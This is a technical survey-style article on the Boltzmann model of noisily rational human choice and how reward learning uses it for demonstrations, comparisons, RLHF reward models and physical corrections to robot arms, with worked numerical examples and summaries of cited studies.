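# The Boltzmann model of human choice in reward learning: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and reward design

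## The Boltzmann model of a noisily rational choice

The Boltzmann model of human choice is a formula that gives the probability that a person will pick each of several options, based on how much the person values them. Better options are exponentially more probable, but every option keeps some chance, so the model allows for mistakes. Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a robot (the literature's word for any artificial agent, with or without a body) works out what a person wants from what the person does. The robot can use the formula to turn an observed choice into a belief about the values behind it. Early work applied the model to demonstrations of a task and to comparisons between two behaviours. From 2017 on, researchers also applied it to a push on a robot's arm, the press of an off switch and the reward function that an engineer writes down.

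### Rewards, and the problem of inferring them

Most of this work uses a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting over time. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends on both. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers over its states. The true reward is the reward function that captures what the person wants, and the robot does not know it.

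To keep the search manageable, early work wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state or a trajectory:

reward(trajectory) = w1 · f1 + w2 · f2 + … + wk · fk

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and described each route by 22 such features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The turns are easy to count, but the robot lacks the weights, such as how many extra minutes a driver would accept to avoid a hard left turn. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used driving as an example of a task where people find it hard to write down such trade-offs. Researchers later moved beyond linear rewards, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*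 (2015) gives the limits of hand-selected features as one reason.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inference problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. As defined, the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Excluding that reward still leaves ambiguity. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that keeps returning to one state, from which chance sometimes carries it on to two others. A high reward at any of the three states would explain its behaviour.

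The problem can also have too few solutions, because people make mistakes. If a driver takes the sensible road ninety-nine times and misses the exit once, the whole record may be optimal only under degenerate reward functions, such as one that is zero everywhere. Ziebart and colleagues criticise an earlier method, maximum margin planning, for this reason. That method looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative.

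An observation model addresses both problems with a formula for the probability of each human action under a given true reward. A slip becomes improbable rather than impossible, and the robot can spread its belief over many reward functions in proportion to how well each one predicts the recorded actions.

### The formula and the robot's update

Let c be the option that the person picks and r a candidate reward function. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, the Boltzmann observation model is

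P(c | r) = exp(beta · r(c)) / Σ exp(beta · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, the options from which the robot supposes the person chose. (How to fix that set when nobody displayed it, and how to attach a reward to an option that is not itself a trajectory, are matters for later sections.) Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number beta is the rationality coefficient. At beta = 0 every option is equally likely, and as beta grows towards infinity the person picks the best option every time. A negative beta would describe someone who leans towards the worse options. The literature calls a person who fits the formula Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational.

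For any two options a and b, the normalizing sum cancels, so the odds of choosing a over b are exp(beta · (r(a) − r(b))). If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one with probability 0.50 at beta 0, 0.73 at beta 1 and 0.95 at beta 3.

To learn from the choice, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the robot's belief in r before the choice, and Z is the same product summed over all candidate reward functions. Suppose a person can cross a garden by a paved path or by the lawn, and the robot considers two hypotheses. In the first, the path is worth 1 and the lawn 0, and in the second, the values are swapped. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each and assumes beta = 1. The person takes the path, which had probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the robot's belief in the first rises to 0.73. If the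 person takes the path again, it rises to 0.88. If the person crosses the lawn the second time instead, the two observations cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

| beta | Probability of the better option | Belief after one choice | Belief after two like choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Beta therefore describes the person and also sets how much the robot learns from each observation. At beta = 0, the robot learns nothing however long it watches. If the robot assumes beta = 3 but the person's choices follow beta = 1, it will be almost certain of the person's taste after seeing them take the path twice, although someone with the opposite taste would do the same about 7% of the time.

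The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the two walks, which is valid only if the choices are independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir get this independence by assuming that the person follows one fixed policy and is trying to collect reward, without exploring. In realistic problems, the calculation is hard to compute because Z and the sum over options can both range over enormous sets. Researchers then draw samples from the belief, as Ramachandran and Amir do, or use the single reward function that makes the data most probable.

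### From psychology to inverse reinforcement learning

The formula is older than reward learning. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive score and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same ratio for choice sets of any size. He started from an axiom which implies that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. He proved that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a positive scale value v and the person picks option i with probability v_i divided by the sum of all the v's. Writing each v as exp(beta · r) gives the Boltzmann formula. The name comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form describes the energy of particles and beta corresponds to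 the inverse of temperature.

Luce's rule can also be derived from a model of noisy choice. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a value in a person's mind, with a fixed part and a random part, and that the person chooses the option with the largest value. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts Holman and Marley's result that this process reproduces Luce's rule exactly if the noise instead follows the double exponential distribution, a skewed bell curve. Yellott then proved that no other distribution does this when the noise is independent and the experiments include choices among three options as well as two.

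Good predictions of choices between two options are weak evidence for the exponential form in particular, because models with other forms can fit such choices about as well. Yellott mentions a large body of paired-comparison data, reported by Dawkins in 1969, that Luce's rule, Thurstone's normal model and a quite different threshold model all fit very well.

Economists also adopted the rule. Daniel McFadden built the multinomial logit model of consumer choice on it, and he credits Thurstone, Marschak and Luce in his account in Access Magazine.

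Ramachandran and Amir introduced the formula to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. In their model, a person chooses one action at a time, and the exponent contains the action's Q-value, which is the total future reward expected from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. They write alpha for beta and describe it as confidence in the person's ability to choose well. To test the method, they simulated two kinds of imperfect agent, one that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Although neither agent chose by the Boltzmann formula, the method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states.

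A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole trajectories rather than individual actions. In their example, three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. The trajectory-level model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas the action-level model splits the probability at every fork, so a route that branches off at the first fork gets one half and the two that separate later get a quarter each. The action-level probabilities change on the way back from B to A, though the roads are the same. Under the action-level model, the best course of behaviour therefore need not be the most probable one.

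They compared the two versions on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the most probable route under the trajectory-level model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average. The action-level model reached 77.3%, and a baseline that predicted the fastest route reached 72.4%. For predicting taxi routes, then, the difference between the two Boltzmann models was statistically significant but small.

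The 2008 model handles worlds with random outcomes only by an approximation. According to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a successor, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, had become the most popular formulation by 2022. The Boltzmann model of a person is still used. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, apply it to a person who is still finding out what is good. They have to add the learning separately because, as they point out, Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise a reward and does not model learning or exploration.

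### The maximum-entropy derivation

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model without appealing to noise. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They formalize this as the condition that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount epsilon.

Many patterns of choice satisfy that condition. To select one, Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which tells a modeller to pick, among all distributions that fit what is known, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The problem is then to maximise entropy subject to

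Σ p(c) · r(c) = max r − epsilon

with the probabilities adding up to 1. Attach a multiplier beta to the reward condition, set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero, and the result is log p(c) = beta · r(c) + constant. That is the Boltzmann formula. Beta is whatever number makes the average come out right, and a larger epsilon means a smaller beta. As epsilon goes to zero, beta goes to infinity. When epsilon equals the gap between the best reward and the plain average over all options, beta is 0. The largest possible epsilon is the best reward minus the worst, and there beta goes to minus infinity. (The appendix prints that difference in reverse order, evidently a slip, since it would make epsilon negative.)

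In the garden, where the options are worth 1 and 0, the expected reward is the probability of picking the better one. If epsilon is 0.27, that probability is 0.73, and beta is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1.

The principle of maximum entropy did no work in that example, because with two options the average already settles the probabilities. It starts to matter with three. Let the options be worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and let epsilon be 0.25, so that the person averages 0.75. Someone could reach this average by picking the best option three quarters of the time and the worst one quarter of the time. Someone else could reach it by alternating evenly between the top two and never touching the third. The maximum-entropy answer is roughly 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with beta at about 1.67. (With only the options 1 and 0, the same epsilon gives a beta of about 1.10, so the conversion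 between the two numbers depends on the choice set.)

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is true of their averaged version of satisficing but not of Simon's original one. A person who accepts any option worth at least 0.5, and has no preference beyond that, is the person who alternates between the top two options. Under the Boltzmann formula, this person would choose the worst option more than one time in nine.

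The derivation is best read as advice to a modeller who knows only the average shortfall. In that case the Boltzmann distribution adds the least further assumption, and any other choice would build in a pattern of error for which the modeller has no grounds. Whether people do err in this pattern is an empirical question. If a person's mistakes are systematic, say because they always overlook the same option, then the modeller knows, or ought to know, more than the average, and the argument no longer supports using this formula.

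### What choices leave undetermined

The Boltzmann model is shift invariant, meaning that adding the same constant k to the reward of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Every exponential in the numerator and denominator gains a factor exp(beta · k), which cancels. Options worth 101 and 100 are therefore chosen with the same probabilities as options worth 1 and 0. Luce's rule has the same property in a different form. Yellott notes that the scale values v are unique only up to multiplication by a constant, so their logarithms are unique only up to an additive constant.

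Choices therefore reveal differences in reward but not its level. A robot cannot tell whether a person loves both options or hates both. If the reward is made of weighted features, the robot also learns nothing about the weight of a feature that has the same value in every option. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two trajectories that both end at the goal, one of which crosses a rug. The robot can learn about the rug from the person's answer, but not about how much the goal is worth. Adding a constant to the reward of every state adds the same total to every trajectory only if all trajectories have the same length, which Jeon and colleagues assume. If lengths differ, the constant does not cancel, and a positive one favours longer trajectories.

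The other ambiguity is one of scale. Reward enters the formula only as the product beta · r, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves every probability unchanged. For example, the better option has a probability of 0.95 when the options are worth 1 and 0 and beta = 3, and also when they are worth 3 and 0 and beta = 1. The first description is of a person choosing carefully when little is at stake, and the second is of a person choosing less carefully when more is at stake. More choices from the same setting can't distinguish the two because, in Thurstone's terms, they determine the size of the noise only relative to the size of the values it perturbs.

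Researchers settle the matter by convention. Ziebart and colleagues have no separate beta in their formula, so their weights absorb it, and large weights can mean either strong preferences or consistent drivers. Others fix the scale of the reward, for instance by requiring the vector of weights to have length 1, and let beta account for the remaining scale. Fixing the scale makes no difference for a planner that optimises perfectly, since multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best. For a noisy person with a given beta, however, it is a restriction, because the scale determines how often the person errs. A value of beta is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the units of the reward, and two published values are comparable only if their rewards share a scale. This affects every attempt to fit beta to human data.

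## How one formula reads both demonstrations and comparisons

The Boltzmann formula requires a reward for every option, but a robot's reward function assigns rewards only to trajectories. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this by asking what reward the sentence "Do not go over the water" has. A person can choose to say that sentence, but it has no reward of its own because it is not a trajectory.

They close the gap by describing every human signal with two ingredients. One is the choice set C, which is explicit if the person saw the options and implicit if the robot has to assume them. The other is the grounding function psi, which maps each option to a robot trajectory or to a probability distribution over robot trajectories. The robot then judges an option by the reward of whatever it maps to. If the person picks c, the general likelihood is

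P(c | r, C) = exp(beta · E[r(psi(c))]) / Σ exp(beta · E[r(psi(c′))])

where E is the average over trajectories when psi gives a distribution. The average matters for an instruction such as "avoid the rug", which many routes satisfy. When psi gives a single trajectory, the average drops out and the exponent is simply beta · r(psi(c)). Jeon and colleagues call a signal a reward-rational choice if, with a suitable choice set and grounding, it fits this formula. They add the word "implicit" because people often choose from options that nobody has listed.

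Comparisons are the easiest case. The robot shows the person two trajectories and the person picks the better one, so the choice set is explicit and has two members. The grounding is the identity, since each option already is a trajectory. With two options the formula is Bradley and Terry's model again, here written as

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta · (r(first) − r(second))))

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward.

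In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The grounding is again the identity. Nobody showed the person any alternatives, so the robot assumes they chose from every trajectory they could have produced. The formula therefore differs between demonstrations and comparisons only in which options the denominator includes.

### What a larger choice set adds

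Suppose there are three possible trajectories, a, b and c. Under hypothesis 1 they are worth 2, 1 and 0, and under hypothesis 2 they are worth 1, 2 and 0. Trajectory c is worst under both hypotheses, which differ only in whether a or b is best. The robot initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and assumes beta = 1.

| What the person does | Probability under hypothesis 1 | Probability under hypothesis 2 | Belief in hypothesis 1 afterwards |
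| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks a over c | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Picks a over b | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Demonstrates a | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Demonstrates c | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The robot learns little when the person picks a over c, because someone with either taste would probably do the same. A demonstration of a is stronger evidence because the person also passed over b, the option on which the hypotheses disagree. The robot could have learned just as much by asking the person to choose between a and b, but it would have had to know to ask about that pair. A demonstration doesn't require this, because the person searches the whole set.

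To learn from a demonstration, the robot has to assume which options the person was choosing among, and it can't check that assumption. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true, so the person likes b best, but they don't know that b exists. They choose between a and c, and demonstrate a about 73% of the time. Each demonstration of a multiplies the robot's odds on hypothesis 1 by about 2.7, and each demonstration of c leaves the odds unchanged, so the robot becomes more confident in the wrong hypothesis as it watches. Jeon and colleagues describe implicit choice sets as both clever and risky for this reason. In a comparison, the robot at least knows which two trajectories it showed.

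### Perfect choice and the half-space picture

In the limit of infinite beta, the likelihood turns into a list of inequalities:

r(psi(c)) ≥ r(psi(c′)) for every c′ in C

A reward function remains possible only if it satisfies all of these constraints. In the example, a demonstration of a now eliminates hypothesis 2. Picking a over c eliminates nothing, since a beats c under both hypotheses, so the belief stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.55. The small rise at beta = 1 came from the person's noise. A noisy person is more likely to pick the better option when the gap in reward is large, so a correct choice is slight evidence of a large gap. A perfect chooser picks the better option whatever the size of the gap, so the choice shows only which option has the higher reward.

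If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the inequalities have a simple geometry. Write w for the vector of weights and F(ξ) for the feature totals of a trajectory ξ. Preferring ξ1 to ξ2 then means

w · (F(ξ1) − F(ξ2)) ≥ 0

The weight vectors that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, a region called a half-space. One comparison cuts away half of the weight space. A demonstration makes one such cut for every alternative trajectory, leaving the region where all the half-spaces overlap. Many of the cuts may be redundant.

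In the rug world of Jeon and colleagues, the comparison was informative only about the rug. A demonstration removes both the weights under which dirtying the rug is good, because some of the alternatives graze the rug, and the weights under which reaching the goal is bad, because others never reach it.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much of the weight space remains consistent with different kinds of feedback in a small grid world, using an error-free simulated teacher. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, because a comparison contributes only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region. A demonstration only ranks the best trajectory from a starting state above the others from that state. Comparisons can also rank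 two mediocre trajectories, or two that begin in different places, and enough comparisons rank all the trajectories.

Larian and colleagues state a proposition that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of possible rewards than demonstrations do. This requires a reasonably rich environment. If only two trajectories exist and they share a start, both kinds of feedback yield the same single inequality. The advantage of comparisons also depends on which pairs the person sees. In a second grid world, where lava was the main hazard, Larian and colleagues found that the two trajectories in a randomly drawn pair seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so many answers were uninformative.

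Even unlimited feedback can leave the reward undetermined, because the environment limits which trajectories anyone can choose. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment allows differences in features that the first never produces, some wrong weights will be consistent with all the feedback a person could give in the first but fail in the second. For example, a robot that has only seen rooms with a rug in every path can't learn the weight on rugs from those rooms, however many demonstrations it gets.

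### Scoring trajectories or scoring actions

The general formula assigns a reward to a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues also allow choices to be grounded in single actions, which are scored by Q-value as in Ramachandran and Amir's method. The choice set is then the actions available in the current state, and the probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Recent work often mixes the two approaches. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, scores comparisons by the total reward of each trajectory and demonstrations by the optimal Q-value of each action. Larian and colleagues do the same.

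The robot can draw different conclusions from the same demonstration depending on whether it scores whole trajectories or individual actions. For example, a left turn might lead to trajectory a, and a right turn to a second fork between b and c. If the person ends up at b, the robot's belief in hypothesis 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 when it scores whole trajectories, and to 0.23 when it scores actions.

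The difference arises because the optimal Q-value is calculated as if the person will make every later choice correctly. Under hypothesis 1, a right turn therefore has a Q-value of 1, the reward of b, even though the model predicts that the person will err at the second fork about a quarter of the time.

A modified quantity, the soft Q-value, removes the discrepancy. It is calculated by exponentiating every continuation's reward, summing the results and taking the logarithm, rather than by using only the best continuation. For the right turn, this gives log(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31. The probability of turning left is then e² / (e² + e^1.31) = 0.67, which equals the trajectory-level probability of a. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two probabilities always agree when actions have deterministic outcomes.

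When chance affects outcomes, scoring whole trajectories can give badly wrong probabilities. Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a safe route always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. One extension of the trajectory formula multiplies each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance events. With beta = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the safe route gets a weight of e, the lucky shortcut gets e/2 and the unlucky shortcut gets almost nothing. The model therefore gives the lucky shortcut a probability of one third and the unlucky one almost zero, as if the person could choose to be lucky, although the shortcut fails half the time.

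The Q-value of the shortcut is its average, −49.5, so under a model that scores options by Q-value, a person would practically never take it. The general formula of Jeon and colleagues gives the same result if the option is the decision to take the shortcut and the grounding maps it to both possible outcomes, because the exponent then contains the average. The problem arises when the robot treats the trajectory that happened to occur as the person's choice.

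### The cost of the denominator

The denominator has two terms for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has one for every possible trajectory. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of moves. The robot can't leave out the denominator, because its value depends on the reward function. Without it, any reward function that gave large rewards to everything would seem to explain the demonstration well.

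Learning runs into the same sum. For a linear reward, the best small change to the weights after one demonstration is in the direction

F(demonstration) − (average of F over trajectories, weighted by their current probabilities)

so the robot raises the weight of any feature that the person collects more of than the current model predicts. Computing the second term again involves all the trajectories.

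Small problems can be solved exactly with dynamic programming. Different trajectories share their endings, so the robot can work backwards from the last step, storing one soft value per state. In a world of 100 states with deterministic moves, the 20-step problem needs about 8,000 terms instead of a trillion. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version that adds up paths of every length up to a limit.

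The shortcut fails when there are too many states to list. With the joint angles of a robot arm, for example, the sum becomes an integral. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes estimating this integral as the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it that way. Researchers can approximate the integral in several ways.

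The Laplace approximation, which *Diversity in Action* (2020) applies to several agents acting at once, replaces the reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function. The exponential of a suitable quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. However, the approximation considers only trajectories close to the demonstration. If a person steers to the left of a table, the robot compares that path with slightly different paths on the left and learns nothing from the person not going right.

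Another approach is to replace the integral with a sum over a manageable list of trajectories. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this with a limited number of feasible trajectories for the car. The list becomes the choice set, and the robot can learn only from the alternatives on it.

Importance sampling also uses a limited number of trajectories, but corrects for how the robot found them. The robot draws N trajectories from some distribution q that is easy to sample, and estimates the denominator as

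Z ≈ (1/N) · Σ exp(beta · r(ξ)) / q(ξ)

Dividing by q(ξ) compensates for trajectories that q produces too often or too rarely. In guided cost learning, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on, q is a policy that the robot trains alongside the reward. The estimate is poor if q rarely produces the trajectories with high reward, since those dominate the sum. Gleave and Toyer add that guided cost learning is well-founded only when the outcome of each action is certain.

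Scoring single actions avoids the long sum, but the robot then has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward to get the optimal Q-values. Baur and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the Q-values, with a penalty in the training objective that ties the two together. Their method approximates the robot's belief by fitting a bell curve to the reward of each state and action.

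*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) changes the choice set. In its method, LEOPARD, the robot treats a demonstration as preferred to trajectories sampled from its own behaviour, and repeats this comparison as that behaviour improves. The person did not really choose among the robot's trajectories, but using them shortens the formula's sum over options and keeps every option in it observable. In simulated tasks with both demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD did better than the usual procedure of learning first from the demonstrations and then from the comparisons. Brown and colleagues generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the results are evidence that the method is efficient but do not show how well its choice set describes people.

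### Comparisons in the training of language models

The comparison form is now used most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the logistic form of the Boltzmann-rational model as the standard model of these choices, with beta usually fixed at one value for all annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise calls the Bradley–Terry model the foundational preference model for RLHF.

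In this setting the reward function is a neural network, the reward model, which assigns a number to a response given its prompt. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log P(chosen over rejected)

With beta = 1, the loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

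A comparison's short denominator is very convenient for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are around 10^470 possible responses of 100 pieces, and treating a written answer as a reward-rational choice would mean summing over all of them. Developers do collect demonstrations, in the form of example answers written by people, but as Brown and colleagues note, they often train the language model to imitate these directly, without inferring a reward.

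*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that two assumptions of the comparison model fail in practice. The first is that preferences depend only on differences in reward. The second is that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers response A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. A reward model gives each response a single number, so it can't represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. However many comparisons that annotator supplies, the best-fitting scores will still rank the responses or tie them.

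## Corrections, switching off and other indirect feedback

In a comparison or a demonstration, the person chooses a trajectory directly. People also give feedback by pushing a robot's arm aside, pressing its stop button, telling it what to avoid or scolding it. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to these signals by giving each one a choice set and a grounding.

| Signal | Choice set | Grounding |
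| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, smoothly deformed to pass through the pushed point |
| Improvement | The robot's trajectory and the person's better version | Each option is already a trajectory |
| Switching off | Press the switch, or do nothing | Pressing: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the planned trajectory |
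| Language | Every instruction that suits the task | Any trajectory that obeys the instruction, all equally likely |
| Reward and punishment | Reward, or punish | Reward: the robot's trajectory. Punishment: the trajectory the person expected |
| State of the world | Every state the world could be in | Any past human trajectory that ends in that state, all equally likely |

### From a push to a trajectory

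Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug to a table along a planned trajectory ξ_R, and at time t a person pushes the arm, shifting its position by Δq. To ground the push, the robot looks for the trajectory closest to its plan that keeps the same ends and passes through the new point:

minimise ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A subject to ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T), ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq

The matrix A defines "closest". Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the closest plan is the old one with a spike in it, because moving any other point adds distance. Jeon and colleagues instead suggest A = KᵀK, where K takes the difference between neighbouring points. The distance is then larger when neighbouring points shift by different amounts.

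If someone pushes the middle waypoint of a five-waypoint plan by 1 and the ends stay fixed, only the second and fourth waypoints are free to adjust. They shift to minimize the sum of squared differences between neighbouring waypoints' shifts. If the second waypoint shifts by x, its two differences contribute x² + (1 − x)², which is smallest at x = 0.5, and the same holds for the fourth. The waypoints therefore shift by 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 1. Shifting only the middle waypoint would give a total of 2.

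The choice of A affects what the robot learns. For a downward push, the smooth deformation lowers the mug's summed height by 2 and the spike lowers it by 1, so the same push would count as twice as much evidence about height with the smooth deformation.

### Learning from the push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating pushes as information about the reward. The usual controllers treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its original path when the person let go. In the notation used so far, their observation model is

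P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w · F(ξ_H) − λ · ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

where ξ_H is the deformed trajectory, w the weights and F the feature totals. The second term is a penalty for effort, with the size of the deformation standing in for how hard the person pushed. It allows for a person who would like the mug lower still but does not want to push any harder.

Bajcsy and colleagues handle the denominator with the Laplace approximation, taken around the robot's own plan, add a bell-shaped prior around the initial weights, and look for the most probable weights. The result is a very simple update:

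new w = old w + α · (F(ξ_H) − F(ξ_R))

The robot compares the corrected trajectory's feature totals with those of its own plan, instead of with the average over all trajectories that it used for a demonstration. In the five-waypoint case with α = 0.1, the downward push lowers the weight on height by 0.2. The robot then replans the whole trajectory with the new weights, so the mug stays low after the person lets go.

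The effort penalty drops out of the update because, after the approximation, it no longer interacts with w. In the exact model it would still matter through the denominator, since λ affects how probable each push is for a person with given weights.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with 10 participants, all with technical backgrounds. Depending on the task, the robot had to carry a cup upright, close to the table, or clear of a laptop. It began each task with the wrong weights. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that yielded to pushes but didn't learn from them. Learning reduced the force people applied (F(1,116) = 86.29), the time they spent pushing (F = 75.52) and the error in the feature that needed correcting (F = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001.

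On seven-point scales where higher is better, participants rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.10 against 1.70, and its collaboration at 4.80 against 1.80. They did not find it easier to anticipate (4.70 against 4.90). One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

The study is good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes, but weak evidence for the formula. The experimenters chose the true reward and showed participants the desired trajectory. The robot had to learn only one weight, for a feature specified in advance. A robot using almost any rule that moved this weight in the direction the push indicated would probably have done better than one that ignored pushes.

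*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) also used simulation to compare the learning robot with a harder baseline, a robot that adopts the deformed trajectory as its new plan without inferring a reward. The baseline robot needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person, because each push fixed only part of the route. The robot that learned a reward avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections.

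They also looked at pushes with unintended effects. Someone who pulls a cup towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the update above treats the tilt as deliberate. Their alternative method updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation where the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by mistake, this method reduced the number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

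With 12 human participants, the benefit was less clear. When both the height and the tilt of the cup needed correcting, updating one weight at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt weight more accurate but learned the height weight less well. In both tasks it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction. It did not significantly change how much force people applied or how long they applied it. Overall, it also did not significantly change the regret of the executed trajectory relative to the ideal trajectory for the true weights.

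### Corrections and improvements

An improvement is a better version of the robot's trajectory that the person supplies. Jeon and colleagues treat it as an ordinary comparison between two trajectories. The choice set for a correction also includes every other push the person could have given, which can completely change the conclusion.

Suppose the robot can carry a mug at heights 0 to 4. It is carrying the mug at 4, and the person moves the mug to 2. Under hypothesis 1, lower is always better, and the reward is minus the height. Under hypothesis 2, the ideal height is 2, and the reward is minus the distance from 2. The robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each hypothesis and assumes beta = 1.

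If the robot interprets the move only as an improvement, it learns nothing, because height 2 beats height 4 by two points under both hypotheses. Its belief in hypothesis 2 stays at 0.5. If it interprets the move as a choice among all five heights, that belief rises to 0.85, because someone who wanted the mug as low as possible would probably have kept pushing. If the model also includes an effort penalty of 0.25 times the squared distance moved, the belief rises only to 0.59, since stopping at height 2 is then also best for a person who wants the mug lower but finds pushing tiring. Jeon and colleagues leave the effort term out of their version of corrections, so their robot would be overconfident here if pushing is hard work.

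Researchers use the word "correction" for both signals. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as a change that improves a segment of behaviour, and train on the original and corrected segments as a comparison. They simulate the feedback with expert policies and keep only the corrections that score higher than the original.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) compared several ways of interpreting corrections, using 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm moving objects. Each method turns a correction into comparisons, with Thurstone's normal noise in place of the logistic function. The paper used KL divergence to measure how well the learned values identified the task's goal. The divergence is 0 when the robot's belief over goals matches the target exactly.

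A single comparison between the corrected trajectory and the robot's planned continuation scored 0.70, where lower is better. Comparing the two at 30 matched points scored 0.07. A third method, which ignored the correction and was based on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in, scored 0.16. It best predicted how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. The training procedure used the true goals, and Wang did not use the learned values to control a robot. Still, on these data, reducing a correction to one comparison discarded much usable information.

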